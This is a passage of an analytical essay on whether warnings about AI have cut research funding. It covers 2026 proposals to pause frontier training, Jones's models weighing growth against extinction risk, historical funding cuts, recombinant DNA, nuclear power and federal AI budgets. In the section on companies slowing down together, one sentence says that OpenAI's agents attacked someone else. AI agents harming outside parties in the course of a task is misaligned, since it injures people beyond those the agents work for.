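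Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further than either company. It would pause training above 10^25 operations until a new federal department has a review process in place, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Outside estimates put GPT-4 slightly above that figure, so the pause would start at roughly the level the 2023 signatories chose. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the permanent ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first criterion would be hard to apply because computers already exceed people at many mental tasks, and regulators would have to decide how many of these tasks a system must do better than people before it is banned.

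The bill was still in committee in November. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers that month, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause, regulation and a ban. But not all Democrats support the bill, and Trump could veto it.

### Training limits and research budgets

None of these proposals would directly cut a research budget. A limit on frontier training restricts what a company may do with its own money and computers. If Congress banned training above 10^25 operations, most university researchers with National Science Foundation grants would carry on as before, because they could never have afforded to train such a model.

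A limit would still affect companies' spending. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect better models, and TechRadar noted that the companies' valuations depend on continued breakthroughs. Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would directly stop some of the spending. So Atkinson's fear that alarm would lead to less money for AI fits Sanders's proposals fairly well but the employees' letter badly.

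Most people who want to slow AI research also want more safety research, and the 2023 letter asked for public funding for it. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including some who led work on capabilities. Atkinson predicted in 2015 that frightened funders would pay only for work on controlling AI. Amodei is voluntarily moving part of a frontier company toward such work, though most of the company's work is still on building AI.

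An exemption for safety work could weaken any limit. A rule like Amodei's might have exempted the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which some safety researchers now blame for speeding up the AI race. Somebody would have to decide which research counts as safety, and companies would have a strong reason to stretch the label to cover more of their work.

### Objections to slowing down

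Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, an extra year or two of caution would mean some patients die just before their cure arrives. The earlier calculation of deaths from a six-month delay applies here too, except that Amodei would be imposing the delay deliberately. He accepts this harm because he thinks progress would still be fast, and he rejects a full pause partly because it would do more harm.

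The second objection concerns China. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies alone gave up "an extra year or two", they would lose that lead and perhaps fall behind. His plan therefore needs either China's agreement or a way to slow China down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants both, along with tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. But a country is less likely to join an agreement with people trying to keep it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called Amodei's idea a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to preserve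 American dominance.

According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a good argument if the winner can control what it has built, but if Amodei is right about the risk of losing control, the first country to build such a machine may not win anything. The two governments have since taken one small step together, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

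In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everybody. If Amodei says yes, his only objection to a pause is that China might not join, and he should work on getting it to join. If he says no, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even when nobody can cheat. Zvi suspects the second, and complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build advanced AI systems safely. Zvi also thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei does, which would leave more time to slow down without China.

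#### Companies waiting for one another

American companies have the same problem with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to the two prisoners in game theory, who would both do better by cooperating but each gain by betraying the other. If every laboratory slows down, they all get more time and none falls behind, but a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers while the others create the danger anyway. So each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do, even if all would prefer to slow down together.

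The events of autumn 2026 fit this description. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, then cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. However, slowing down first may hurt a company less than the companies fear. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have liked something else in the announcement, but they evidently didn't panic.

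Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can be careful without a treaty. But leaving the decision to each company works best when a careless company suffers the harm itself, and OpenAI's agents attacked someone else.

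#### Who would set the pace

Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating only frontier laboratories would let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this objection, since a start-up like Argil would not have to comply with the rules. But a small company would lose the exemption just as it became capable enough to compete with Anthropic. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

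Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a different complaint about the same conflict of interest. He favours regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow everyone down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, and Amodei now says much the same. Karpf's objection is therefore mostly to companies choosing the limits, and it has little force against limits set by an independent agency.

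An independent agency would still need to know what companies are doing. Zvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but do not show them everything an employee sees, to protect the companies' intellectual property. This is a serious weakness in Amodei's plan, because he describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying every later promise. Casar objected to the plan by telling Amodei that laws are better than blog posts, and Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing up on the gas, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

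### How an economist weighs growth against extinction

All these arguments depend on how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones addressed that question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to use it. When they stop, both the growth and the danger end, and they keep what they have gained.

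Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and *T* the number of years. If consumption starts at 1, people choose *T* to maximise the chance of surviving multiplied by how good life is for the survivors:

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(e^{gT})$$

Here *u* is the satisfaction that a given level of consumption brings, counting death as zero. The best time to stop is when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

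The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each further purchase matters less to them. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. That is less than the 10 on the right side, so people should use AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to satisfaction, which economists call logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 in 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer but have run a one in three risk of extinction. In the second row of the table, extra consumption loses its value faster.

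| Assumptions | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility; 1% risk a year | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Faster-diminishing utility; 1% risk a year | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| Either kind of utility; 2% risk a year | 0 | Today's | 0% |

So two people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to run AI for four years or forty. The answer is also sensitive to the danger itself. In the third row, the yearly risk doubles and the right side of the equation falls to 5, which is already less than 6, so people should never start.

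If the value of extra consumption falls at the faster rate, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. On these numbers, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, so nobody should accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. Jones found that the answer changes a great deal if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. As a rough illustration, someone who cared only about their life expectancy would accept almost a 50% risk of immediate death for a treatment that doubled their remaining years. Amodei's hopes for medicine are therefore a much stronger argument for speed than his hopes for economic growth. But this reasoning counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations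 from existing and a delayed cure would not.

The simple model doesn't let people use a delay to make AI safer, which is what Amodei and the 2023 signatories want. The yearly risk stays the same however long people wait, so a temporary pause achieves nothing in the model. In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones let people reduce the risk by giving up some consumption now to pay for safety. They should keep spending until the satisfaction they lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the satisfaction they expect to gain from a better chance of survival.

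Jones's rough calculation starts from what Americans pay to avoid ordinary dangers. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending around 5% of national income a year could be worthwhile. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of his simulations, the best amount to spend each year was at least 1% of national income, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if people cared nothing for future generations.

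These amounts depend on whether the spending works. The 5% assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it could remove only half, the spending would be worth about half as much. If nobody knew how to make AI safer, people should spend nothing on trying, though they might then have a better reason to stop building AI.

A slowdown can be treated as a trade of lost income for lower risk. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to economic growth. A year's delay then leaves people about 1% poorer in every later year, which adds up to 0.4 of a year's income over 40 years. By Jones's valuation, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth roughly a year's income, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.4 percentage points. If AI adds ten points to growth, the delay has to lower the risk by about four points, and by more if AI would also have saved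 lives during the delay. Amodei expects a delay of a year or two to reduce the risk "greatly", but he hasn't said what the risk would be with or without it.

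## Whether fear has cut research funding before

AI research lost much of its funding at least twice, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and people have turned against other technologies that frightened them. If fear caused the funding losses, Atkinson had good reason to expect it to cause more. Otherwise, people who want to protect AI research should worry about whatever did cause them.

Funders have mostly cut research because they or the public feared where it would lead, because its results disappointed them, because of an accident, or because of a policy that had little to do with the research. These causes overlap, since accidents usually frighten people too. Funders may also hide their real reasons. A company that fears for its sales can call a project a waste of money, and if an official drops a proposal out of fear, the loss won't appear in any budget. Past cases can therefore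 show how much fear contributed to the known cuts, but they can't prove that nobody else lost a grant because of it.

### IBM around 1960

IBM is the most likely case of fear leading to cuts in AI research. Nathaniel Rochester, who worked there, helped to organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where AI got its start. Among his colleagues, Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers, Alex Bernstein wrote one that played chess, and Herbert Gelernter wrote one that proved theorems in school geometry. Around 1960 IBM withdrew its support from most of this work. The usual explanation is that customers and shareholders felt uneasy about thinking machines.

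That explanation combines two separate complaints. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, a National Chengchi University (NCCU) article by Wu Yi-Chieh in Taiwan, quotes the account in Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*. According to McCorduck, shareholders complained about waste, asking IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., to explain "the money being wasted on playing games". The sales executives were worried about fear, because customers might find the machines "so psychologically threatening" that they would refuse to buy them.

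In this passage, McCorduck doesn't mention any customer who refused or say that the sales executives asked for cuts to research. The executives responded with a publicity campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron", able to do only what people told it to. Wu, citing Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, adds that Watson had had enough and that the company suspended its AI projects. This doesn't settle whether the waste or the threat mattered more to him.

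John McCarthy, who had advised Gelernter on the geometry program, remembered it differently. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), he described "a purge of artificial intelligence" at IBM in 1959. He put much of the blame on a philosopher who thought AI could never work. He mentioned only afterwards that there was "allegedly some PR aspect", because IBM thought machines as smart as people would be bad for its image. The company was trying to sell computers to businesses and wanted the machines to look "as familiar and unfrightening as possible".

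McCarthy was working at MIT by 1959 and was speaking thirty years later. He suggested that Aspray ask Rochester, Samuel or "one of the villains" exactly what had happened. When he checked the transcript, McCarthy (1990) found few errors but warned that some of his answers had been "too sketchy" and that somebody might misinterpret them. His account therefore supports the story about fear only as hearsay, and he ranked fear behind ordinary scepticism.

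The best documentary evidence is an internal IBM report from about 1960 that argued strongly against broad support for AI. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, mentions the report but gives no reason for its conclusion. According to the same history, IBM continued some work on checkers and chess, although McCarthy said that "everything was wiped out". Samuel certainly stayed at IBM. When Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people might lose control of fast machines, Samuel published a refutation there a few months later. If McCarthy's date is right, the purge came before Wiener's article and can't have been caused by it.

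McCarthy also said that IBM did no AI "officially" until 1983. But according to the National Research Council, IBM had one of the few groups anywhere working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary in the mid-1970s, work that anybody would now call AI. The group used statistical methods that many AI researchers then considered foreign to their field, which may have made it easier for IBM to support the work without calling it AI. If customers really were afraid, they may have feared the name more than the research.

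Nobody gives a figure for what IBM cut. McCarthy remembered projects of two or three people who had no computers of their own. The cut still affected a sizeable part of a tiny field, and talented people left. Gelernter returned to physics and Bernstein became a psychiatrist. But much more money soon came from the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, which opened a computing office in 1962. One of the agency's projects, at MIT, had an annual budget of $2.3 million and spent about a third of it on AI.

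Fear probably helped to end AI research at IBM, though disbelief and the complaint about waste may have been enough on their own. The story fits Huang's version of the funding-loss argument better than Atkinson's, because a company cut its own spending and no legislator was involved. But it is weak evidence about the effect of warnings, because there is no sign that public warnings of catastrophe had frightened IBM's customers, and the chess program alone could have frightened them.

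### The first AI winter

Americans grew more afraid of computers in the early 1960s, worrying that "cybernation", the combination of computers and automatic machinery, would put millions out of work. President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, an essay in Technology's Stories, Garvy (2018) found that this fear was fading by the late 1960s, as people realised that AI's pioneers had promised more than they could deliver. DARPA began to cut its AI funding soon afterwards.

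DARPA expanded AI research most dramatically while the public was worried about automation and cut back after the worry had faded, which doesn't fit well with the argument that fear costs research its funding. This doesn't mean that fear attracts money. The expectation that machines would do almost any job gave some people a reason to fear AI and officials a reason to fund it, and both reasons disappeared when no such machines were built. It also helped that DARPA's managers answered to the Pentagon rather than to factory workers. The comparison with today is limited, because losing a job is a much smaller disaster than the ones people warn about now.

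#### Machine translation

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a system that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and they expected to solve machine translation within a few years. American agencies funded another decade of work. In 1964 the government asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of seven scientists chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess the results.

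ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no shortage of human translators. It recommended more basic research on language, but the funding agencies gave more weight to its criticism and drastically cut their spending on machine translation. Wu suggests that fear of being replaced, including by translation machines, contributed to the stagnation that followed. This is unlikely, at least for translation, because ALPAC's main complaint was that the machines couldn't replace human translators.

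#### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, in the middle of the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Pentagon to support only research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Many people disliked how much of American science the armed forces paid for and feared the military's influence. The amendment was not aimed at AI, but AI researchers were unusually exposed to it because DARPA supplied most of their money and had let them choose their own problems.

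The amendment seems to have reduced AI researchers' freedom more than their funding. According to the National Research Council, the flow of DARPA's money to Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much", but DARPA's managers wanted interim reports and more tangible results. This is hard to reconcile with the essay in Technology's Stories, which describes cuts. Both accounts could be true if the main centres kept most of their budgets while particular kinds of research lost theirs.

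#### Lighthill and speech recognition

In 1972 the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the field. He concluded that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he was especially critical of robotics. The British government then ended its support for AI, including robotics, at most universities.

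American officials noticed the Lighthill report. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a clearer military purpose, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where the pioneering mobile robot Shakey had been built. Historians and participants disagree about how much the report influenced this shift. The AI researcher Saul Amarel said it "didn't affect this country".

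DARPA's speech understanding programme shows that a funder can be disappointed by research that is going fairly well. The agency committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971 and intended to pay for another five. It wanted a system that could recognise 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest and may have exceeded the target, but nobody had fully settled the rules of the test beforehand, and some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed. The agency dropped the second five years, which would have been worth $15 million at the same rate.

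J.C.R. Licklider, who had started DARPA's support for AI, thought that the programme had met its main objectives but lacked "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. The leading commercial program of the late 1990s, made by Dragon Systems, descended from work that two Carnegie Mellon students had done in the cancelled programme. Funders can therefore be as wrong to cut research out of disappointment as out of fear. Patients or customers who wait longer for a useful machine are no better off if a badly designed test caused the delay.

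The AI researcher Hans Moravec put much of the blame for the cuts on his colleagues. He recalled that many had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" and had promised DARPA too much. He was describing the whole field, so it would be unfair to blame any one group, but he was there and had no obvious reason to make his own profession look worse.

### The second AI winter

American officials' fear of falling behind Japan raised AI budgets in the 1980s. Japan began a large "fifth generation" computer project in 1982, and the next year DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, and the Navy a system for managing air battles.

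Researchers were uneasy about the boom, and a 1984 AAAI panel discussed how it might end. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", Japan gives up, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. He said that neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely, though people often credit the panel with predicting the second winter.

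McDermott and colleagues also disagreed about how disappointment would reach the people with money:

- Roger Schank of Yale thought that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared that large companies would hire untrained people for their AI groups, get little from them, and complain to the Secretary of Defense.
- John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would leave. He expected them to learn what the technology could do and adjust.
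- Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among companies, but expected government funding to continue and probably grow.

One of the panellists, Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, also raised the public's fears about AI. He had just attended a seminar on AI with members of the public, and found them worried about surveillance, unemployment and feeling like a cog in a machine. He thought such fears were "just as strong" as the inflated hopes. He wanted researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" with sober ideas about AI's effects, because reporters would then have less need of sensational headlines. Horvitz acted on much the same idea 24 years later. None of the panellists predicted in their opening remarks that the field would lose its funding because of these fears.

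Ohlander was right for several years. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Research Council.

| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Total without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| DARPA's basic research only | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

Total funding was still rising in 1988, when the winter had supposedly begun. DARPA cut its basic AI research by almost a fifth that year, but civilian agencies made up the difference. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates the end of new Strategic Computing spending on AI to 1988, which is compatible with the table because an agency can refuse new projects while still paying for old ones.

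The clearest losses came later or affected companies. American Heritage reports that the Pentagon dropped its self-driving battlefield truck in 1989. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included basic research on AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. But the Pentagon hadn't abandoned AI, since DARPA was still spending about $60 million in 1995 on an applied programme in intelligent systems and software.

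Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. That market collapsed suddenly in 1987, because ordinary workstations from firms like Sun Microsystems had become good enough and cost much less. People kept finding uses for expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, but many of these systems failed as soon as a problem fell slightly outside their rules. Defence contractors missed their targets for the big Strategic Computing projects, and the government shifted its interest towards other uses of fast computers, such as weather prediction. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI would produce the next big advances.

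These are all reasons to think that AI was too weak or too expensive, and none of them involves fear of powerful machines. The AI winters do support university researchers' fear that grand predictions of any kind, including warnings, will bring on another winter. But people who sell AI have a much stronger interest in raising investors' expectations than people who warn about it, so a rule against raising expectations would have to apply to sales pitches first.

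### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists publicly raised an alarm about their own research in 1974, so their case is a closer test of what a warning does. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes from a tumour-causing virus. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

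The pause lasted about seven months. At Asilomar in February 1975, some 140 scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and required its grantees to follow them. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

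By then people outside the profession were alarmed too. Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, and in July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a three-month halt to such work and later extended it. A committee of local residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides. It recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. A few other towns and states adopted their own rules. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

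The rules hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines required the highest level of security for work with human genes, so the group went to Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological weapons, where the experiment failed. A rival team, which included scientists from the new company Genentech, built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines were less strict about synthetic DNA, and that team succeeded the same year. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but came to think the whole episode was a waste of time and money.

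But the NIH funded more and more recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s, and private investors joined in. Genentech was founded in 1976, the year of the guidelines and the Cambridge halt, and when it went public in 1980 its share price more than doubled within the first hour. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 as experiments failed to produce the feared organisms. American regulators approved insulin made in bacteria in 1982. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

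This is good evidence that a frank warning from scientists, followed by strict rules, need not ruin a field. But the biologists had several advantages. They named the experiments that worried them and soon proposed a remedy, which was a small burden compared with the expected benefits. The danger also turned out to be smaller than they had feared. Nobody knows whether investors would have been as patient if a laboratory organism had made people ill in 1977.

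The comparison with AI has also changed since 2009, when Horvitz and Selman could still contrast the biologists' urgency with AI's slow progress. AI is no longer progressing slowly. But Amodei is asking rival companies to slow the work their revenue depends on, whereas Berg's group asked people who mostly worked in universities and depended on public grants to postpone a small part of their research.

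### Nuclear power

Russell and Ng both cite nuclear power as a warning for AI, but they explain its decline differently. Russell blames the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which he says "severely curtailed" the industry's growth. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng blames exaggerated fear, which he says oil companies worked for years to create. He thinks this fear led to millions of early deaths from air pollution because people burned other fuels instead.

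These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The accident at Three Mile Island is not known to have killed anyone. If it turned people against nuclear power because they thought it had endangered thousands of lives, then the accident caused an exaggerated fear, and both contributed to the decline. It is more useful to ask how much of the decline would have happened without either, and whether warnings, as opposed to accidents, made the public more afraid.

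#### The American decline

In the United States, much of the decline came before Three Mile Island, the first of Russell's accidents. Utilities ordered reactors in record numbers in the early 1970s and then almost stopped. They cancelled dozens of orders before the accident, and they never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and the accident.

Weak demand was one reason. Americans had been using about 7% more electricity every year, which doubles consumption in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, that growth rate fell by more than half, and utilities found they had planned too many power stations of every kind. Reactors were also becoming much more expensive, partly because builders managed large projects badly and partly because regulators kept adding requirements, sometimes during construction.

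Delay itself was expensive because utilities borrowed heavily at high interest rates. For example, a utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 12% for a plant that couldn't yet sell power would owe about $250 million more after a two-year delay. Public fear could raise costs in this way if opponents went to court or persuaded regulators to demand changes. This makes fear hard to separate from cost, since some of the new safety rules addressed real defects and others did little except reassure people.

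Three Mile Island then gave investors a financial reason not to fund new reactors, even if they were certain that the accident had harmed nobody's health. The damaged reactor had been in commercial service for about three months, and the cleanup cost roughly $1 billion.

#### Other countries

Russell's explanation fits some other countries better. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed its reactors by 1990. Germany decided within months of Fukushima to speed up its exit from nuclear power, although its own plants were not exposed to tsunamis. In both countries an accident abroad turned voters and governments against a working domestic industry. France, which had little oil or coal, is a counterexample. Its state-owned utility built many reactors to a few standard designs and kept building them after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

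Russell also reports that the world added new nuclear capacity from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. This comparison makes the accident look more important than it was. A reactor often takes most of a decade to plan and build, so the plants that opened just before Chernobyl had mostly been ordered in the 1970s. Fewer reactors would have opened in the 1990s even without the accident, because utilities had been ordering fewer since well before 1986.

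Ng offers no evidence that oil companies created the fear. Some oil money reached environmental groups that opposed nuclear power, but Exxon and Gulf Oil also owned nuclear businesses in the 1970s and would have lost money from a panic. His estimate of the deaths is more plausible, because smoke from coal kills many people and nuclear power has killed comparatively few. But it includes only the deaths that more reactors would have prevented, so it depends on how many reactors utilities would have built without the fear. Utilities in the United States might have built fewer than Ng supposes, given the cost and the weak demand.

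#### Reactors and research

Research funding is a separate matter from reactor construction. The Three Mile Island accident led American utilities to set up an institute to improve plant safety and gave regulators new questions to study. Rich countries' public spending on nuclear fission research fell in the following years, but so did their spending on energy research in general, as oil became cheap again.

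The nuclear comparison is therefore poor for university research on AI. It is better for frontier AI, because companies need enormous data centres to train new models. Like power stations, these data centres take years to pay for themselves and need permission from local people who may get little in return, and delays are expensive for a company that has borrowed to build them.

### How far these cases resemble AI now

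The AI winters happened partly because the field depended on very few funders. When DARPA or the British research council cut funding, researchers had almost no other source of money. Companies now pay for most frontier AI, and no single official can stop them by ending a programme. But several of these companies are betting that more capable models will earn back the cost of the data centres. If they are wrong, many of them could cut their spending at once, much as customers for Lisp machines stopped buying together in 1987.

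In 1960 AI was a curiosity that might embarrass IBM's main business, so IBM could drop it without losing much. AI is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, so even frightened customers would be more likely to make them change their products than abandon their research. Nvidia is closer to IBM's sales executives, since it sells computers and would like people to be less afraid of what runs on them.

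Recombinant DNA and nuclear power, the cases that aroused the most fear, ended very differently. Biologists warned of the dangers of recombinant DNA before any accident, and their field grew. Nuclear power had accidents, but it also had high costs and customers who could burn coal instead. AI's prospects may therefore depend less on how frightening the warnings are than on whether something goes badly wrong. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of this, though it was much less serious than Chernobyl.

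| Case | What the field lost | Main causes | Part played by fear | Likeness to AI now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, about 1960 | A few very small projects | Disbelief, complaints of waste, worry about sales | Probably some | Low: AI is now the main product |
| Machine translation, 1966 | Most American funding | Disappointment | Little or none | Moderate: hopes are high again |
| Mansfield Amendment, 1969 | Freedom to choose problems, some money | Unrelated policy | Fear of the military, not of AI | Low for companies, higher for universities |
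| Lighthill's survey, 1973 | Support at most British universities | Disappointment | Little or none | Low: there are now many funders |
| DARPA's speech programme, 1976 | A planned five-year extension | Disappointment, badly defined tests | None | Moderate: tests still mislead funders |
| Second AI winter, from 1987 | The Lisp machine market, then some DARPA research | Disappointment, cheaper computers | Little or none | High if AI earns less than it costs |
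| Recombinant DNA, 1974–79 | Months or years on some experiments, but no lasting loss of money | Scientists' own warnings | Large | Moderate: credible warnings, but stronger rivalry |
| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | Most new reactors in some countries, and existing plants in a few | Cost, weak demand, accidents, regulation | Large in Italy and Germany, uncertain in the United States | High for data centres, low for research grants |

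## How AI spending has moved since the warnings of 2015

Atkinson warned in 2015 that alarm could cut off funding for AI research, and eleven years of budgets show roughly what happened. Government grants and company money should be considered separately, partly because Atkinson worried so much about legislators, and partly because company totals are now large enough to hide any change in grants. The company figures also can't be added together, because some money would be counted twice. OpenAI spends some of its investors' money on renting computers, and the firm that owns the computers buys chips, so the same dollar can count as both investment and capital spending.

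### American government research

In 2015 the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research, according to the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The figures for fiscal year 2025 in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the government's yearly account of its computing research, add up to $4.2 billion. Atkinson had wanted AI research to double or triple, and by this measure it nearly quadrupled. The real increase was smaller, because prices rose by about a third and agencies now count AI differently.

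According to NITRD, agencies have counted spending on AI research consistently only since the budget request for 2020, so there are no good figures for the years just after the Washington panel. There are figures for the period around the pause letter of March 2023. Spending on nondefence AI research fell by almost 5%, from $3.12 billion in fiscal 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024. Congress had agreed to limit spending in a deal over the national debt, and it cut the National Science Foundation's whole budget by about 8% that year, though a fall in AI spending is also what we would expect if Atkinson were right. The White House then asked for 11% more for AI research in 2025.

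#### The cut proposed for 2026

The second Trump administration's request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, would have made a much bigger cut, reducing spending on AI research by a third. The table shows NITRD's figures in millions of dollars. The second column covers research mainly about AI, and the third covers the AI portion of other computing research, such as robotics or the analysis of medical data.

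| Fiscal year | Mainly AI | AI within other computing research | All AI research | All computing research | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 | 11,218 | 35% |
| 2025, estimated | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 | 11,631 | 36% |
| 2026, requested | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 | 7,832 | 36% |

The request would have cut AI research by the same proportion as other computing research, leaving its share at 36%. If officials had been cutting AI research because they feared AI, it should have lost more. Research mainly about AI would have fallen by 22%, compared with 35% for everything else in computing. The gap would have been wider at the National Science Foundation, where the request cut computing research by 57% but research mainly about AI by 25%.

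NITRD gives two main reasons for the reductions. Agencies usually spend more than they request in important fields, because they receive more good proposals than they planned for, and they are also looking for savings and efficiency. The first reason explains little, because the White House's 2025 request for nondefence AI research and NITRD's later estimate for that year were both about $3.3 billion, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same programmes. So the reductions came mostly from the administration wanting to spend less on nearly all computing research.

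Neither reason involves fear of AI. Officials can conceal their motives, but these officials also wrote that federal research should help the country achieve "global dominance in AI". In its own 2026 budget request, the NSF proposed training more people for AI research.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave all five agencies that the report covers more for 2026 than the president had requested, so the last row of the table is probably lower than what agencies will spend. Atkinson expected legislators to panic, but in this case they protected research from the White House.

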